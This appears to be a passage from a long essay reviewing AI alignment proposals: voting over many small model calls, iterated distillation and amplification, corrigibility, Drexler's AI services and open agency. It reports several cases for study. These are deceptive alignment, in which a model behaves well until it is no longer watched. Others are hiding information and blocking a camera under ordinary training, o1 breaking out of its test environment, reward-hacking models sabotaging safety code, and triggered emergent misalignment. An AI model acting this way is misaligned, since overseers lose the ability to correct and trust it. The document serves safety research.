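| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

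Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. In the actual run, gpt-4.1-mini made about one error in a thousand when its replies were short. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves if the required lead is three votes, but only about 35% if it is two.

Much weaker components would also work. A model that was right only 60% of the time could finish a million steps with a 96% chance of no error if the system required a lead of 42 votes, which would take about 210 votes per step. That is a lot of computation, but not an absurd amount. If the model is right less than 50% of the time and there is a single rival answer, voting makes errors more likely, and requiring a larger lead makes them more likely still. So extra calls can make a system more reliable if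 its components are usually right, but they can't be relied on to produce an idea that none of its components is likely to have.

Meyerson and colleagues also considered having each call handle several moves. A model that is right on 99% of moves would get a block of a thousand entirely right only about once in 23,000 tries, so getting enough matching replies to settle a vote would take an enormous number of calls. They conclude that the cost of running the model rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. On this task, the smallest pieces work best, even though each one does very little.

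This result doesn't show that many small calls are generally better than one long run. The calculation assumes that a model working on a long piece never detects its own mistakes. The experiment also left out models with tools, and a model that can run code could solve the puzzle with a short program. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that such programs exist and say they wanted to study how far a model can carry out instructions.

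### What the voting formula leaves out

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so getting a step wrong once doesn't make a model more likely to get it wrong again. In a trial that ran 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, no move had an error both times. In the full run, however, step 10,241 took 18 votes. For the right answer to be three votes ahead only after 18, at least eight votes must have been wrong. That would practically never happen if errors were independent and occurred at a rate of one in a thousand.

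In the sample replies, some of the mistakes came from misreading the order of the disks. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg's list began with disk 14 and ended with disk 2. Some replies took disk 14 to be the top one and put disk 13 on that peg, although the much smaller disk 2 was on top. Some of them added disk 13 at the front of the list and others added it at the end. The system required exact matches, so it counted these as two different answers. If the confused replies had all written the position in the same way, their votes would have counted together against the correct move. Extra votes afterwards confirmed that the correct answer was the most common, but no one could have known that beforehand without knowing the solution.

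Meyerson and colleagues reduced such repeated errors by discarding as suspect any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The error rate jumped to around one in ten once a reply passed about 700 tokens, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and contradictory. The filter mainly reduced the number of moves at which the first two votes were both wrong, and hardly changed the average error rate.

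The components were also weak only in a limited sense. Each had a tiny job, but the model behind it, gpt-4.1-mini, is a black box that can also write essays and computer programs. Meyerson and colleagues argue that narrow jobs make components easier to confine and audit, and that a system that can run on small models avoids the dangers of more powerful ones. Both are reasonable hopes, but the run didn't test them because the puzzle gave the model no opportunity to do harm.

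A greater limitation is that people supplied both the strategy and the division into moves. Meyerson and colleagues did this on purpose, to separate carrying out a plan (execution) from coming up with one (insight). Knowing the right answer to every step also let them measure the error rate before they began, and they note that this may be harder for other problems. Much like Yudkowsky's one-day workers, the calls carried out a program that none of them understood. Together they solved the puzzle because somebody had understood it beforehand.

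In a smaller experiment, gpt-4.1-mini had to multiply two five-digit or two six-digit numbers and split up the problem itself. Some calls proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the smallest pieces or combined the results. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones right, well above what the model managed alone. This is progress toward models dividing up tasks themselves, but long multiplication is a procedure that people worked out long ago, and any model will have been trained on it many times.

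Meyerson and colleagues' central open question is whether there are important problems that can't be divided in this way, or whose division would take too much computation to find. They are somewhat encouraged that every calculation a language model does is already a long series of simple operations on a chip, and they hope that some useful division lies between that level and the whole problem. But no one can follow a model's reasoning by reading those operations, so their existence doesn't show that there are steps both small enough to be safe and understandable to people. In the Towers of Hanoi, the missing insight would have been easy to get, since models asked for a strategy usually suggest the one in the prompt, but for a problem that no one has solved, finding the strategy may be the piece that takes eight hours.

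## Does iterated distillation and amplification keep its components safe?

Every call in the Towers of Hanoi run handled a single move. In IDA, only the overseer's own job stays that small, because each round of training teaches the next model to do a whole team's work in one call.

### How the component grows

In the fifteen-minute example, if distillation loses nothing, the work inside a single call grows about tenfold each round:

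| Model | Jobs inside one call | Equivalent working time |
|---|---|---|
| A[0] | 1 | 15 minutes |
| A[1] | 11 | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| A[2] | 111 | about 28 hours |
| A[3] | 1,111 | about 7 forty-hour weeks |
| A[4] | 11,111 | about 16 months of forty-hour weeks |

To train A[4], the developers use answers from H and ten copies of A[3]. H does one of the 11,111 jobs behind each answer herself, and the other 11,110 happen inside black boxes. Decomposition therefore provides the training signal by showing the developers what a good answer to a hard question looks like. Distillation then combines the pieces into a single model again.

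Christiano's case for IDA depends on keeping the components aligned, not on keeping them small. According to *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the hope is that a whole AI will stay aligned with its user's interests if developers train every learned component with IDA and build the other parts, such as search or logic, to preserve alignment too. The argument works like a proof by induction. Each time the process repeats, a team of aligned members must itself be aligned, and training must add no harmful aims.

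Christiano aims for a system that tries to do what its overseer wants and is about as capable as one trained by some comparable method without this protection. He does not promise that it will never misunderstand an instruction or cause an accident, or that it will solve every problem a person can solve.

### Why small errors might correct themselves

No model will share H's values exactly, and if every round distorted them a little, A[4]'s values might end up far from H's. Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* (2017) that the model doesn't need to share H's values exactly, but does need to be corrigible. He defines this broadly as helping people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control of it.

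Christiano argues that an AI assistant can fairly easily predict that its client would want to correct its mistakes, even if it is wrong about her other preferences, such as what she likes for lunch. Similarly, judging whether a plan would mislead someone takes less skill than devising the deception. A system that makes these judgments correctly will help people repair its other errors, and if it helps to build a successor, it will try to make the successor closer to what people want. He calls this a basin of attraction. Developers only have to build a system that starts somewhere inside the basin, and later rounds should move it towards the middle. A growing team's aims might still drift, but the team would try to notice and correct the drift as long as it remained corrigible.

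Christiano grants that learned corrigibility gives no protection if the learning fails on unusual inputs. Yudkowsky worried that an AI might seem corrigible while it was weaker than people and then behave in extreme ways once it was more intelligent. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, so a smarter system would have no separate principle to reinterpret. Another critic suspected that the broad basin contains systems that only seem corrigible until they are strong enough to betray their users. Good behaviour in the early rounds can't rule this out, because such systems would also behave well then.

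### One bad copy in a large team

Even if copies of H are almost always helpful, a big enough team will contain an exception. Let each job in the tree have one chance in 100,000 of going badly wrong, and let one bad job spoil the final answer. The chance of a spoiled answer from 11,111 jobs is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^11,111 ≈ 10.5%

Christiano proposed to counter this with reliability amplification, which combines several copies that usually behave well into a group that does so more often. Three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They then vote for all the proposals they approve of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy fails independently with probability ε, and two good copies can always outvote a bad one, the group fails only when at least two copies are bad:

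P(group fails) = 3ε² − 2ε³

With ε at 1%, a group of three fails about 0.03% of the time. A team whose ten helpers are all such groups has about a 0.3% chance of including a failure, less than the 1% for a single copy, so later rounds can become more reliable as they become more capable. If ε is 10%, however, each group fails 2.8% of the time, and the team has about a 25% chance of including a failure. Leaving H's own mistakes aside, when ε is above about 3.5%, the team is more likely to include a failure than a single copy is to fail, even with this ideal kind of voting.

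This resembles the voting in the Towers of Hanoi run, but there each position had one correct reply, so matching replies could be counted. A request for advice has many good answers. If each copy chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies with different good answers can't recognise each other's as good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. If the group takes the first step of one copy's long plan and that copy then goes wrong, the other two may not understand the plan well enough to continue. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could also win the discussion. Christiano thought that if reliability amplification did not work well, cascading failures could be fatal to attempts to build a strong aligned system out of weak ones.

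### Inputs that corrupt every copy

Voting doesn't help when the input itself causes the failure. A sufficiently clever argument for sabotage might convince H, and it would then convince ten copies of H too. Christiano calls such a message an attack. It might come from an outside enemy or appear by chance in a helper's reply.

*Universality and security amplification* describes his plan for making a group harder to attack than any of its members. The group splits each question into simpler ones until it reaches questions too simple to split, whose complexity he writes as k⁰. If the simplest attack on a person has complexity kᴬ, the plan requires

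k⁰ < kᴬ

so that no question that someone has to read whole is complex enough to contain an attack. This is much like the requirement that the smallest useful piece be no larger than the largest safe piece, except that it limits what a worker reads and says nothing about how much thinking she does.

Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q by how rarely it would come up if a person picked questions at random:

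k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability of picking Q. He did not expect this to be the right definition in the end, but it explains why a lack of context might protect a worker. "When did this happen?" might be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. Because so many larger questions lead to it, it comes up often and counts as simple. In his model, a subquestion is certain to be simpler than the question it came from if nobody could guess that question from it with more than one chance in 2N, where N is the number of subquestions. For H's ten, that is one chance in 20.

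He also suggested testing whether simple questions are safe by having people write them and look for attacks. Someone who wrote a question every 30 seconds, forty hours a week, would produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would produce two million. He thought that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as by random choice, so ten people could in effect check 100 million random questions. He felt fairly safe relying on 10^8 questions to contain no attack and quite unsafe relying on 10^30, but he did not know where between them attacks would begin. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^8 possible two-word messages, and it takes seven or eight words to reach 10^30, so he was fairly confident only about extremely short messages.

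### Tiny messages and rich messages

A high-bandwidth overseer can read whatever she has time for, as H does when she reads a page of the design document. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only messages from a fixed, limited set and passes everything else between her helpers without looking at it. She might learn that a sentence contains a list of words, then ask other copies about the individual words without reading the sentence herself. Christiano called this meta-execution, and later added that it could not solve the security problem by itself.

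The set of messages is finite, so developers could in principle record H's answer to each one and replace her with a lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a lookup table could do original science, no matter how often the system consulted it, should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

Some abilities are lost when tasks are divided this finely. Bilingual people translate by reading whole sentences, and most couldn't write down everything they know about translating. Christiano proposed splitting such tasks anyway and accepting worse results. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. He hoped it could make up for the loss by learning from dictionaries, translators and other outside sources, if it learned to use them safely.

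Wei Dai replied in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that people's sense of how to be helpful may be like their knowledge of French. To understand a request, someone has to work out what the user probably means, weigh her wishes and notice when an instruction is ambiguous. If H can do this only when she sees the whole request, an overseer made of tiny pieces will take everything too literally. Learning from outside sources brings back the same problem, because if the system consults a person in long messages, it may corrupt her and then learn from her in that state, but short messages won't convey what she knows. Wei Dai also asked what IDA would still contribute if the system had to learn helpfulness from elsewhere.

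He gave the example of a user who asks an AI to make some money, and the AI hacks into a bank without knowing that she would object. Christiano classed this as incompetence and thought that a capable system would probably avoid it. The system would be incorrigible only if it hid the break-in because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. This distinction is useful because people can recover from many mistakes if the system doesn't resist correction. But most of what worried Wei Dai then remains to be solved as a problem of ability, which is what tiny messages limit most. Another participant thought that overseers with more information might be competent but no longer reliably corrigible, and that tight restrictions might keep them corrigible but make them incompetent. He wasn't sure that any level in between would make them both competent and corrigible enough.

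*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites a recent experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual and reading-comprehension questions that divide easily, but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks captured what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. The experiment tested a method of evaluation and did not involve training a model by IDA. Still, recognising deception is one of the things an IDA overseer most needs to do, and in this experiment dividing the task removed the information she would need.

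Even an overseer who sees enough must ask her helpers the right questions. Christiano warned against asking for the fastest way to make the user some toast, because the answer could involve something the user would hate. He thought it better to ask for a fast method together with its advantages and drawbacks, worked out at the same time as the method. He didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to remain corrigible, and he considered this an unsolved theoretical problem.

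### A model with aims of its own

Distillation could go wrong even if the team works perfectly and every answer it gives is honest and helpful. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) pointed out that training selects a network for its outputs, not for how it produces them. The network might produce good outputs by searching for plans that achieve some objective, and that objective may not be the one the developers intended. They compare this to human evolution, which selected people for having descendants but still produced people who use contraception.

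The difference may not show during training. If a model values praise from H, honest answers will earn it praise as long as H can tell they are honest. A model that understood it was being trained might imitate the team closely so that the developers wouldn't change it, then pursue other aims later. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. They also argue that a network is more likely to learn search when a task is too varied for it to store a separate response to every situation. By that argument, A[4] is more likely to learn search than A[0]. A[0] only has to imitate fifteen minutes of someone's work, while A[4] has to compress sixteen months of it into one call, and the developers leave it free to find a shortcut.

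Christiano had used a similar example himself. Aliens simulate evolution to breed a mathematician, then take some humans out of the simulation and set them problems. The humans solve every problem because they expect to die otherwise, but they would behave differently if they saw a way to escape. The aliens can't tell this from the humans' answers, but they might if they could read the humans' thoughts.

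Christiano replied that a harmful failure of this kind takes intelligence, and that training develops only the abilities a model uses during training. A model that would betray its overseer under certain conditions must therefore already be doing some of the relevant thinking during training, such as checking whether those conditions hold. The overseer could look for this thinking while the model answers ordinary training questions, without having to imagine every situation the model might later meet. Christiano described the argument as extremely subtle, and it depends on people or their AI helpers being able to read the model's thoughts. He also advised developers against simply retraining a model whenever they found something alarming, since many rounds of this could leave only the failures they don't understand. If they were at all unsure of their methods, he thought they should treat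 such a discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) assessed whether each proposal's training target is good and, separately, whether the trained model adopts that target. Amplification mainly helps with finding a good target. To help the model adopt it, Hubinger's versions add either continued oversight during training or a special form of adversarial training.

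### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make a model fail and then training it on them. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out a version with a detector C, which estimates how likely an output is to be catastrophic. If the model M gives the output M(x) to the input x, an adversary looks for the distribution D of inputs that gives the highest average value of

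C(M(x)), with x drawn from D

while the developers train M to make the same average as low as possible. If M is smarter than C, however, it may find catastrophic outputs that C rates as harmless.

IDA is supposed to deal with this by using H and her helpers as the detector. But the team that trains A[4] consists of H and ten copies of A[3], and if distillation were perfect, A[4] would be as capable as that team. To stay ahead, the overseer would need more helpers or more time than the model she is checking. Christiano said that these methods were much more likely to work with an overseer significantly smarter than the model.

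Rare failures are a problem even for a perfect detector. Christiano considered a case where finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year of searching would then turn up 24 failures and a second year just one more, while a model in wide use could run into many others. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a research agenda that Christiano helped guide, would make the adversary's task easier by letting it describe a situation without producing it. For example, a tester can't show a model a real newspaper from next year, but she can ask what the model would do if it saw one. To use the answer, she would need a way to tell how the model would really behave.

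In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Redwood Research tried ordinary adversarial training on a filter meant to block story continuations in which someone gets injured. The training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find an injury the filter had missed, from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that helped them search and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. This is progress, but they could still beat the filter in less than an hour. An injury in a story is much easier to recognise than a subtle betrayal in an answer that took the equivalent of sixteen months to work out. Christiano named the difficulty of getting good behaviour in the worst case as one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI systems built with present methods might be impossible.

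### Experiments with IDA and related methods

The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues tested whether a model can learn a task from answers to smaller questions. In one of the five tasks, the model received a rule for rearranging items and had to work out where an item would be after k rearrangements. The overseer, a hand-written script, asked where the item would be after half that many, then asked again from the new position. Models trained this way learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than models trained directly on the correct answers. Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary. It supports the claim that amplification can teach a model something its overseer couldn't do in one step. It couldn't show whether models stay aligned over repeated rounds of amplification and distillation, because a scripted overseer has no values to pass on and a model has no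 opportunity to deceive anyone in a puzzle about rearranging items.

Others have since treated the cycle mainly as a way to make models more capable. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, a fictional company gets "huge returns" from IDA. *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports* criticises that passage's use of evidence. The scenario says that early versions had worked for years on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Developers can discard bad answers to such tasks before distillation, but they cannot do this for most of the questions that Christiano designed IDA to handle.

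In a more recent experiment, *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one way to stop a component from learning harmful plans. They trained models on tasks with several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards earlier steps for what happens later, so a model can learn to use an early step to set up a trick. Under MONA (short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), each step earns only its immediate reward and an overseer's rating of how useful the step looks. The overseer can consider a step's long-term effects when rating it, but the model gets no extra reward if a trick works later.

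Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings:

- A language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy.
- A language model reviewed a loan application in one step and made the decision in the next. The rewards favoured decisions based on a personal characteristic that it wasn't supposed to pass on, and ordinary training taught it to hide that information in the review.
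- An agent in a small grid world pushed boxes into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera with one box and then collect extra reward for another.

MONA prevented the trick in all three settings without the overseer having to recognise it. Two of the settings had only two steps, and the third was a simple simulation, so this is evidence that the method works on a small scale. One drawback is that the model won't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see the value of its early steps. If developers base her ratings on how earlier attempts turned out, the incentive to set up tricks may return. MONA limits the multi-step planning that training rewards, but it doesn't make the reasoning within a step any easier to see. If one step is a whole call to A[4], a great deal could still go wrong inside it.

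Approval has limits when the work goes beyond what people understand. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) rejects IDA as too weak to matter much but tries to save the idea of an AI that acts only as its current supervisor would approve. Such an AI would reject a plan to brainwash its supervisor because she would object to it now. But a capable AI would have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so it would need a learned substitute for her, which might be wrong in ways that she isn't. She also couldn't judge a plan that relied on physics she had never heard of. IDA was supposed to solve both problems by giving the supervisor stronger and stronger helpers, and the post offers no finished alternative.

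Two other recent methods avoid parts of the problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) is meant for tasks that don't divide easily. It divides the supervision instead, so specialists can rule out wrong answers in their own fields even when none of them knows the right one. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) deals more directly with what distillation hides. During training, a weaker model takes over from the stronger one at random points, and the stronger model is rewarded only if the pair succeeds. The stronger model therefore has to leave work that the weaker one can continue, as the Project Euler volunteers had to leave notes for whoever came next. This encourages the stronger model to write steps that others can follow, though it may still do reasoning that it never writes down.

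## Do AI services stay narrow and bounded as they become capable?

IDA's designers hope to keep a component safe as it becomes more capable by training it to share its overseer's aims. Drexler relies more on keeping the component's task bounded, and argues that even an extremely capable service can do one such task, finish it and stop.

### Why high ability need not bring large ambitions

Drexler's 2019 report argues against a familiar picture of superintelligence, in which a single agent with open-ended goals improves itself until nobody can control it. Such an agent would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources, because these help with almost any long-term goal. Drexler responds with a claim made by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did much to spread this worry, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If so, a highly intelligent system can have a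 goal that ends in ten seconds, and a system with that goal gains nothing from surviving until next year.

Drexler is content for a service to have broad knowledge, even at a superhuman level. A translator, for example, would do better work if it knew a great deal of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, since people write about all of these. He relies on the pressure for efficiency described earlier to keep it working only on the text it is given. Developers can add to that pressure by penalizing the system during training for the computing power it uses and for side effects that people would care about. The penalties needn't match real costs, so a designer who is worried about elaborate plans can penalize planning more heavily.

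Drexler also separates building a service from using it. A translation system in use doesn't need the machinery for making better translation systems. A development service can collect experience from many copies, train a new version and leave engineers time to test it before release. Self-driving cars could learn this way from the millions of miles a whole fleet drives each day. AI could therefore speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself.

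Planning can be a separate role too, with a person making the final decision. Drexler thinks developers can train an adviser to predict what will happen if the client follows its advice, without rewarding it for getting the client to agree. He concedes that competition may still favour advisers whose messages appeal to people for the wrong reasons. He expects companies and armies to let AI make tactical decisions, where reaction time matters. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and are less urgent, and people have time to evaluate advice, so he sees little incentive to give up control of them.

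Some of these claims are about what a component can do. Drexler writes that skills far from a system's task will be "reliably absent", so a translation system won't be able to guide a vehicle. Other claims are about what a component will try to do. A translator that knows chemistry could probably describe a poison, but he expects it to have no goal of its own that would require one. Since he allows for very capable components, his safety argument depends mainly on the claims about motives, with missing skills as a useful second layer of protection.

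He doesn't think either layer is automatic. He says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He expects someone to build a general agent unless others actively prevent it, and he grants that good AI services would make building one easier.

### Who coordinates the services?

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is sympathetic to part of this forecast. Ngo thinks services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system that can do nearly everything. He objects because of the dilemma described earlier, and adds that a combination of weak services has to compete with unified agents, so how small a service can be and still be useful depends on what rivals are building.

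His example is the essay he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote, and he couldn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another did the writing. An AI system might well have separate modules, he says, but developers would get better results by letting it learn its own modules and interfaces than by insisting on ones that people understand. Calling those modules "services" would not make the system safer, just as calling each lobe of the brain a service would not make a person less dangerous.

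Ngo also asks what would choose and combine the services for an unfamiliar job. A coordinator would need broad knowledge and strong planning skills. Because complex plans take a long time to play out, its training would probably have to reward it over long periods, so it would lack the short horizon that makes a translator safe. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the coordinator out of bounded services too. If so, they disagree about whether such a coordinator could compete. Drexler does count coordination as another service. The engineering design system described earlier suggests how this could work when a customer can specify what she wants built. It is harder to picture for a company's strategy, where much of the job is choosing goals.

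Ngo also expects efficiency to push people out. Once a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI proposes or the way another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep her. The combined system may then end up with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. One reply to Ngo was that the executive could stay without slowing things down much, like a driver who follows a navigation app but checks that the road isn't closed. Ngo answered that the executive would then resemble a board of directors, with the AI as the real chief executive.

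Even if services are much safer than agents, Ngo would put most technical research into agents. If agents posed a 50% risk and services a 5% risk, cutting the risk from agents by a tenth would remove five percentage points, more than the four and a half removed by cutting the risk from services by nine-tenths. The percentages are illustrative, and the conclusion would change if research on services were much easier. It also depends on unified agents being built, which he considers likely because he doubts that countries and companies could agree to prevent it.

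### Would agents outcompete tools?

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect AI tools to become agents. A tool, such as a navigation app, supplies information for a person to act on, while an agent, such as a self-driving car, acts by itself. One reason is that people use the app to get somewhere, so they will prefer the car once it works well enough.

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If a person's checks take up a share h of the time each decision needs, then even an infinitely fast AI can't speed up the whole process by more than

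1/h

If she takes half the time, the limit is a factor of two, and if she takes a tenth, it is a factor of ten. Removing her removes the limit. She may also become the least reliable part of the process. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

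Chess has an undisputed winner, though, so everyone can see when the human is making things worse. A director who vetoes a profitable plan because it involves bribery lowers her company's profits, but she is there to veto such plans. Gwern's argument is therefore better evidence that companies will be tempted to remove people than that removing them loses nothing useful.

Gwern's other argument is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A program that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next will often learn more from the same resources. He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps. The proof compares only the best possible systems, so it doesn't show which systems developers will find or which are safe. Gwern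 also counts a network's choice of which parts of an input to concentrate on as an action, but a translator that concentrates on the difficult words in a sentence is still a bounded service. The argument challenges Drexler's position only where the useful actions take place in the outside world and over a long time.

CAIS includes services that take actions, such as driving a car, and agents built for particular tasks, so Drexler isn't defending tools in Gwern's sense. He denies that anyone needs one general agent with open-ended goals. In 2023, he still knew of no persuasive argument that such an agent would be more valuable than a well-organised group of services. But he thought language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them. A reader suggested one reason why, which is that someone who wants more money would value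 an agent she could tell to earn it by any means, with hardly any supervision.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because customers want it. It also argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1, which was given a bounded task but broke out of its test environment to fix a test that wasn't working. A bounded task limits what counts as success, but developers have to limit the permitted means separately. Drexler's penalties for side effects are meant to do this, but they only work if developers anticipate the side effect or can train a model to recognise it.

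### One model in every role

Developers now train a foundation model on a very broad range of data, then adapt it to particular tasks with written instructions or a little further training, known as fine-tuning. In 2019, it was natural to imagine a separate model for each service. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post, describes its writer's impression from Drexler's report that developers would train a model from scratch for every task in the economy, as cheaply as the task allowed.

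The post illustrates the savings with invented prices: $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch, or $999 billion for a foundation model plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task costs the same either way, but a thousand tasks would cost $1,000 trillion from scratch and only about $2 trillion with the shared model. General intelligence is already present in that shared model, whereas with services built from scratch it is a name for the whole collection.

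This removes much of the protection that Drexler expected from missing skills. The same model can translate for one customer and write programs for another, and it has both abilities during every call. Drexler's claims about motives have held up better. He had always said that broad knowledge was compatible with a bounded task, and in 2023 he took language models to show that general abilities can support focused roles. But he also found them far from reassuring, because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also act out the worst kind of agent.

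Services built on the same model may share its faults. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* notes that a problem in a foundation model could spread through the economy, though the few companies that make such models might also be easier to control. A reader of the post pointed out that backup systems protect against failures only if they don't all fail together. Voting in the Towers of Hanoi run had the same weakness when several replies misread the disks in the same way.

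Another reader proposed enforcing the boundaries from outside the model. An ordinary program, written and checked by people, would control the process, calling the model only for small jobs and erasing the model's inputs after each one. A second network would check whether each new input resembled the training data by compressing it and trying to reconstruct it. If the reconstruction was poor, the input would probably be unfamiliar, and the program would hand control to a simpler, more trusted system, much as a self-driving car can fall back on basic lane-following or brake. This seems well suited to a robot that stacks boxes. It would be less useful in scientific research, where the purpose is to investigate the unfamiliar and no simpler system could take over.

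### When narrow training has wide effects

Adapting a general model to one job may also change how it behaves outside that job. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's general model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming help. In each example, a user asked for code, and the reply contained a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

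On eight questions chosen to bring out the effect, about 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some said that AIs should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The effect almost disappeared when the model was trained on the same flawed code but the user asked for it for a computer security class. The first model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code, and not just how to write it.

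In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and otherwise seemed normal. This is a problem for Drexler's plan to test each service before release, because a tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have approved the model.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced stronger effects by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), tiny by current standards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) offers an explanation. A model learns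 to imitate many kinds of people from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice seems to make it act more like a character who would give such advice, even on unrelated subjects. The researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to misaligned characters, and could make the bad behaviour stronger or weaker by adjusting them. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to largely reverse the change.

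Ordinary specialisation doesn't appear to have this effect, since a model that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code stayed well behaved. The danger is that developers may reward bad behaviour without noticing. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared.

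Training a model on a narrow task can therefore change its behaviour outside that task. This counts against Drexler's hope that strong optimisation for a bounded task will keep a component focused on it, at least if the component starts as a general language model and the reward has a flaw. But the results suggest fairly easy remedies, and they don't show that a fine-tuned model pursues a long-term plan.

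### Could smaller models do most of the work?

One way to recover Drexler's original picture would be to use models that lack general ability. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, argue for this in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They observe that an agent program mostly calls its language model for a few repetitive jobs, such as turning a request into a command or filling in a form. They suggest recording these calls, sorting them into types, training a small model for each type, and using a large general model only for the rest.

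The NVIDIA paper defines small models as those with under roughly ten billion parameters. It estimates that running a seven-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running a model ten or more times its size. After examining three open-source agent programs, it estimates that small models could take over 40% to 70% of their model calls. These percentages are based on judgement, without rebuilding the programs and measuring how well they worked. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the subject because it develops small models and sells the chips that run both small and large ones. Cheaper agents could lead its customers to run many more of them.

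The proposal is plausible for routine work, and the Towers of Hanoi run supports it. But the share of calls that can be replaced is weak evidence of where the difficult thinking happens. If 70 calls out of 100 fill in forms and the other 30 decide what to do, replacing the 70 leaves the model that makes the decisions as large as before. The argument does give designers a good reason to stop using a powerful model for jobs that don't need one, which reduces the number of places where something could go badly wrong.

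### General models with narrow instructions

Commercial systems have divided work between agents without making each agent a specialist in Drexler's original sense. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a product that answers complicated questions by searching the web. A lead agent, running on the company's Claude Opus 4 model, planned the research and started several subagents, which searched at the same time and reported back. The subagents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper but still general model that could also write essays or programs. Each subagent received a goal, a format for its answer, advice on which tools to use and the limits of its task.

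On Anthropic's own test of research tasks, this arrangement did 90% better than a single Opus 4 agent. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. When the lead agent's instructions were too vague, subagents repeated one another's searches or misinterpreted their tasks. The Project Euler volunteers had similar trouble when nobody left them a clear next step.

The division of roles resembles CAIS, but the boundaries are different. A subagent stays on its task because it is instructed to and because the surrounding software limits its tools and information. The software's limits hold whatever the model is like inside, but whether the model follows its instructions depends on its motives.

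### Open agency

Drexler's later proposal, the open agency model, makes more allowance for general models. Some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, others carry out limited steps, and others monitor the results. The combined system can pursue a large goal as an agent would, but people can inspect the proposed plans and choose between them. A single general model could fill several of the roles, with different training or instructions for each.

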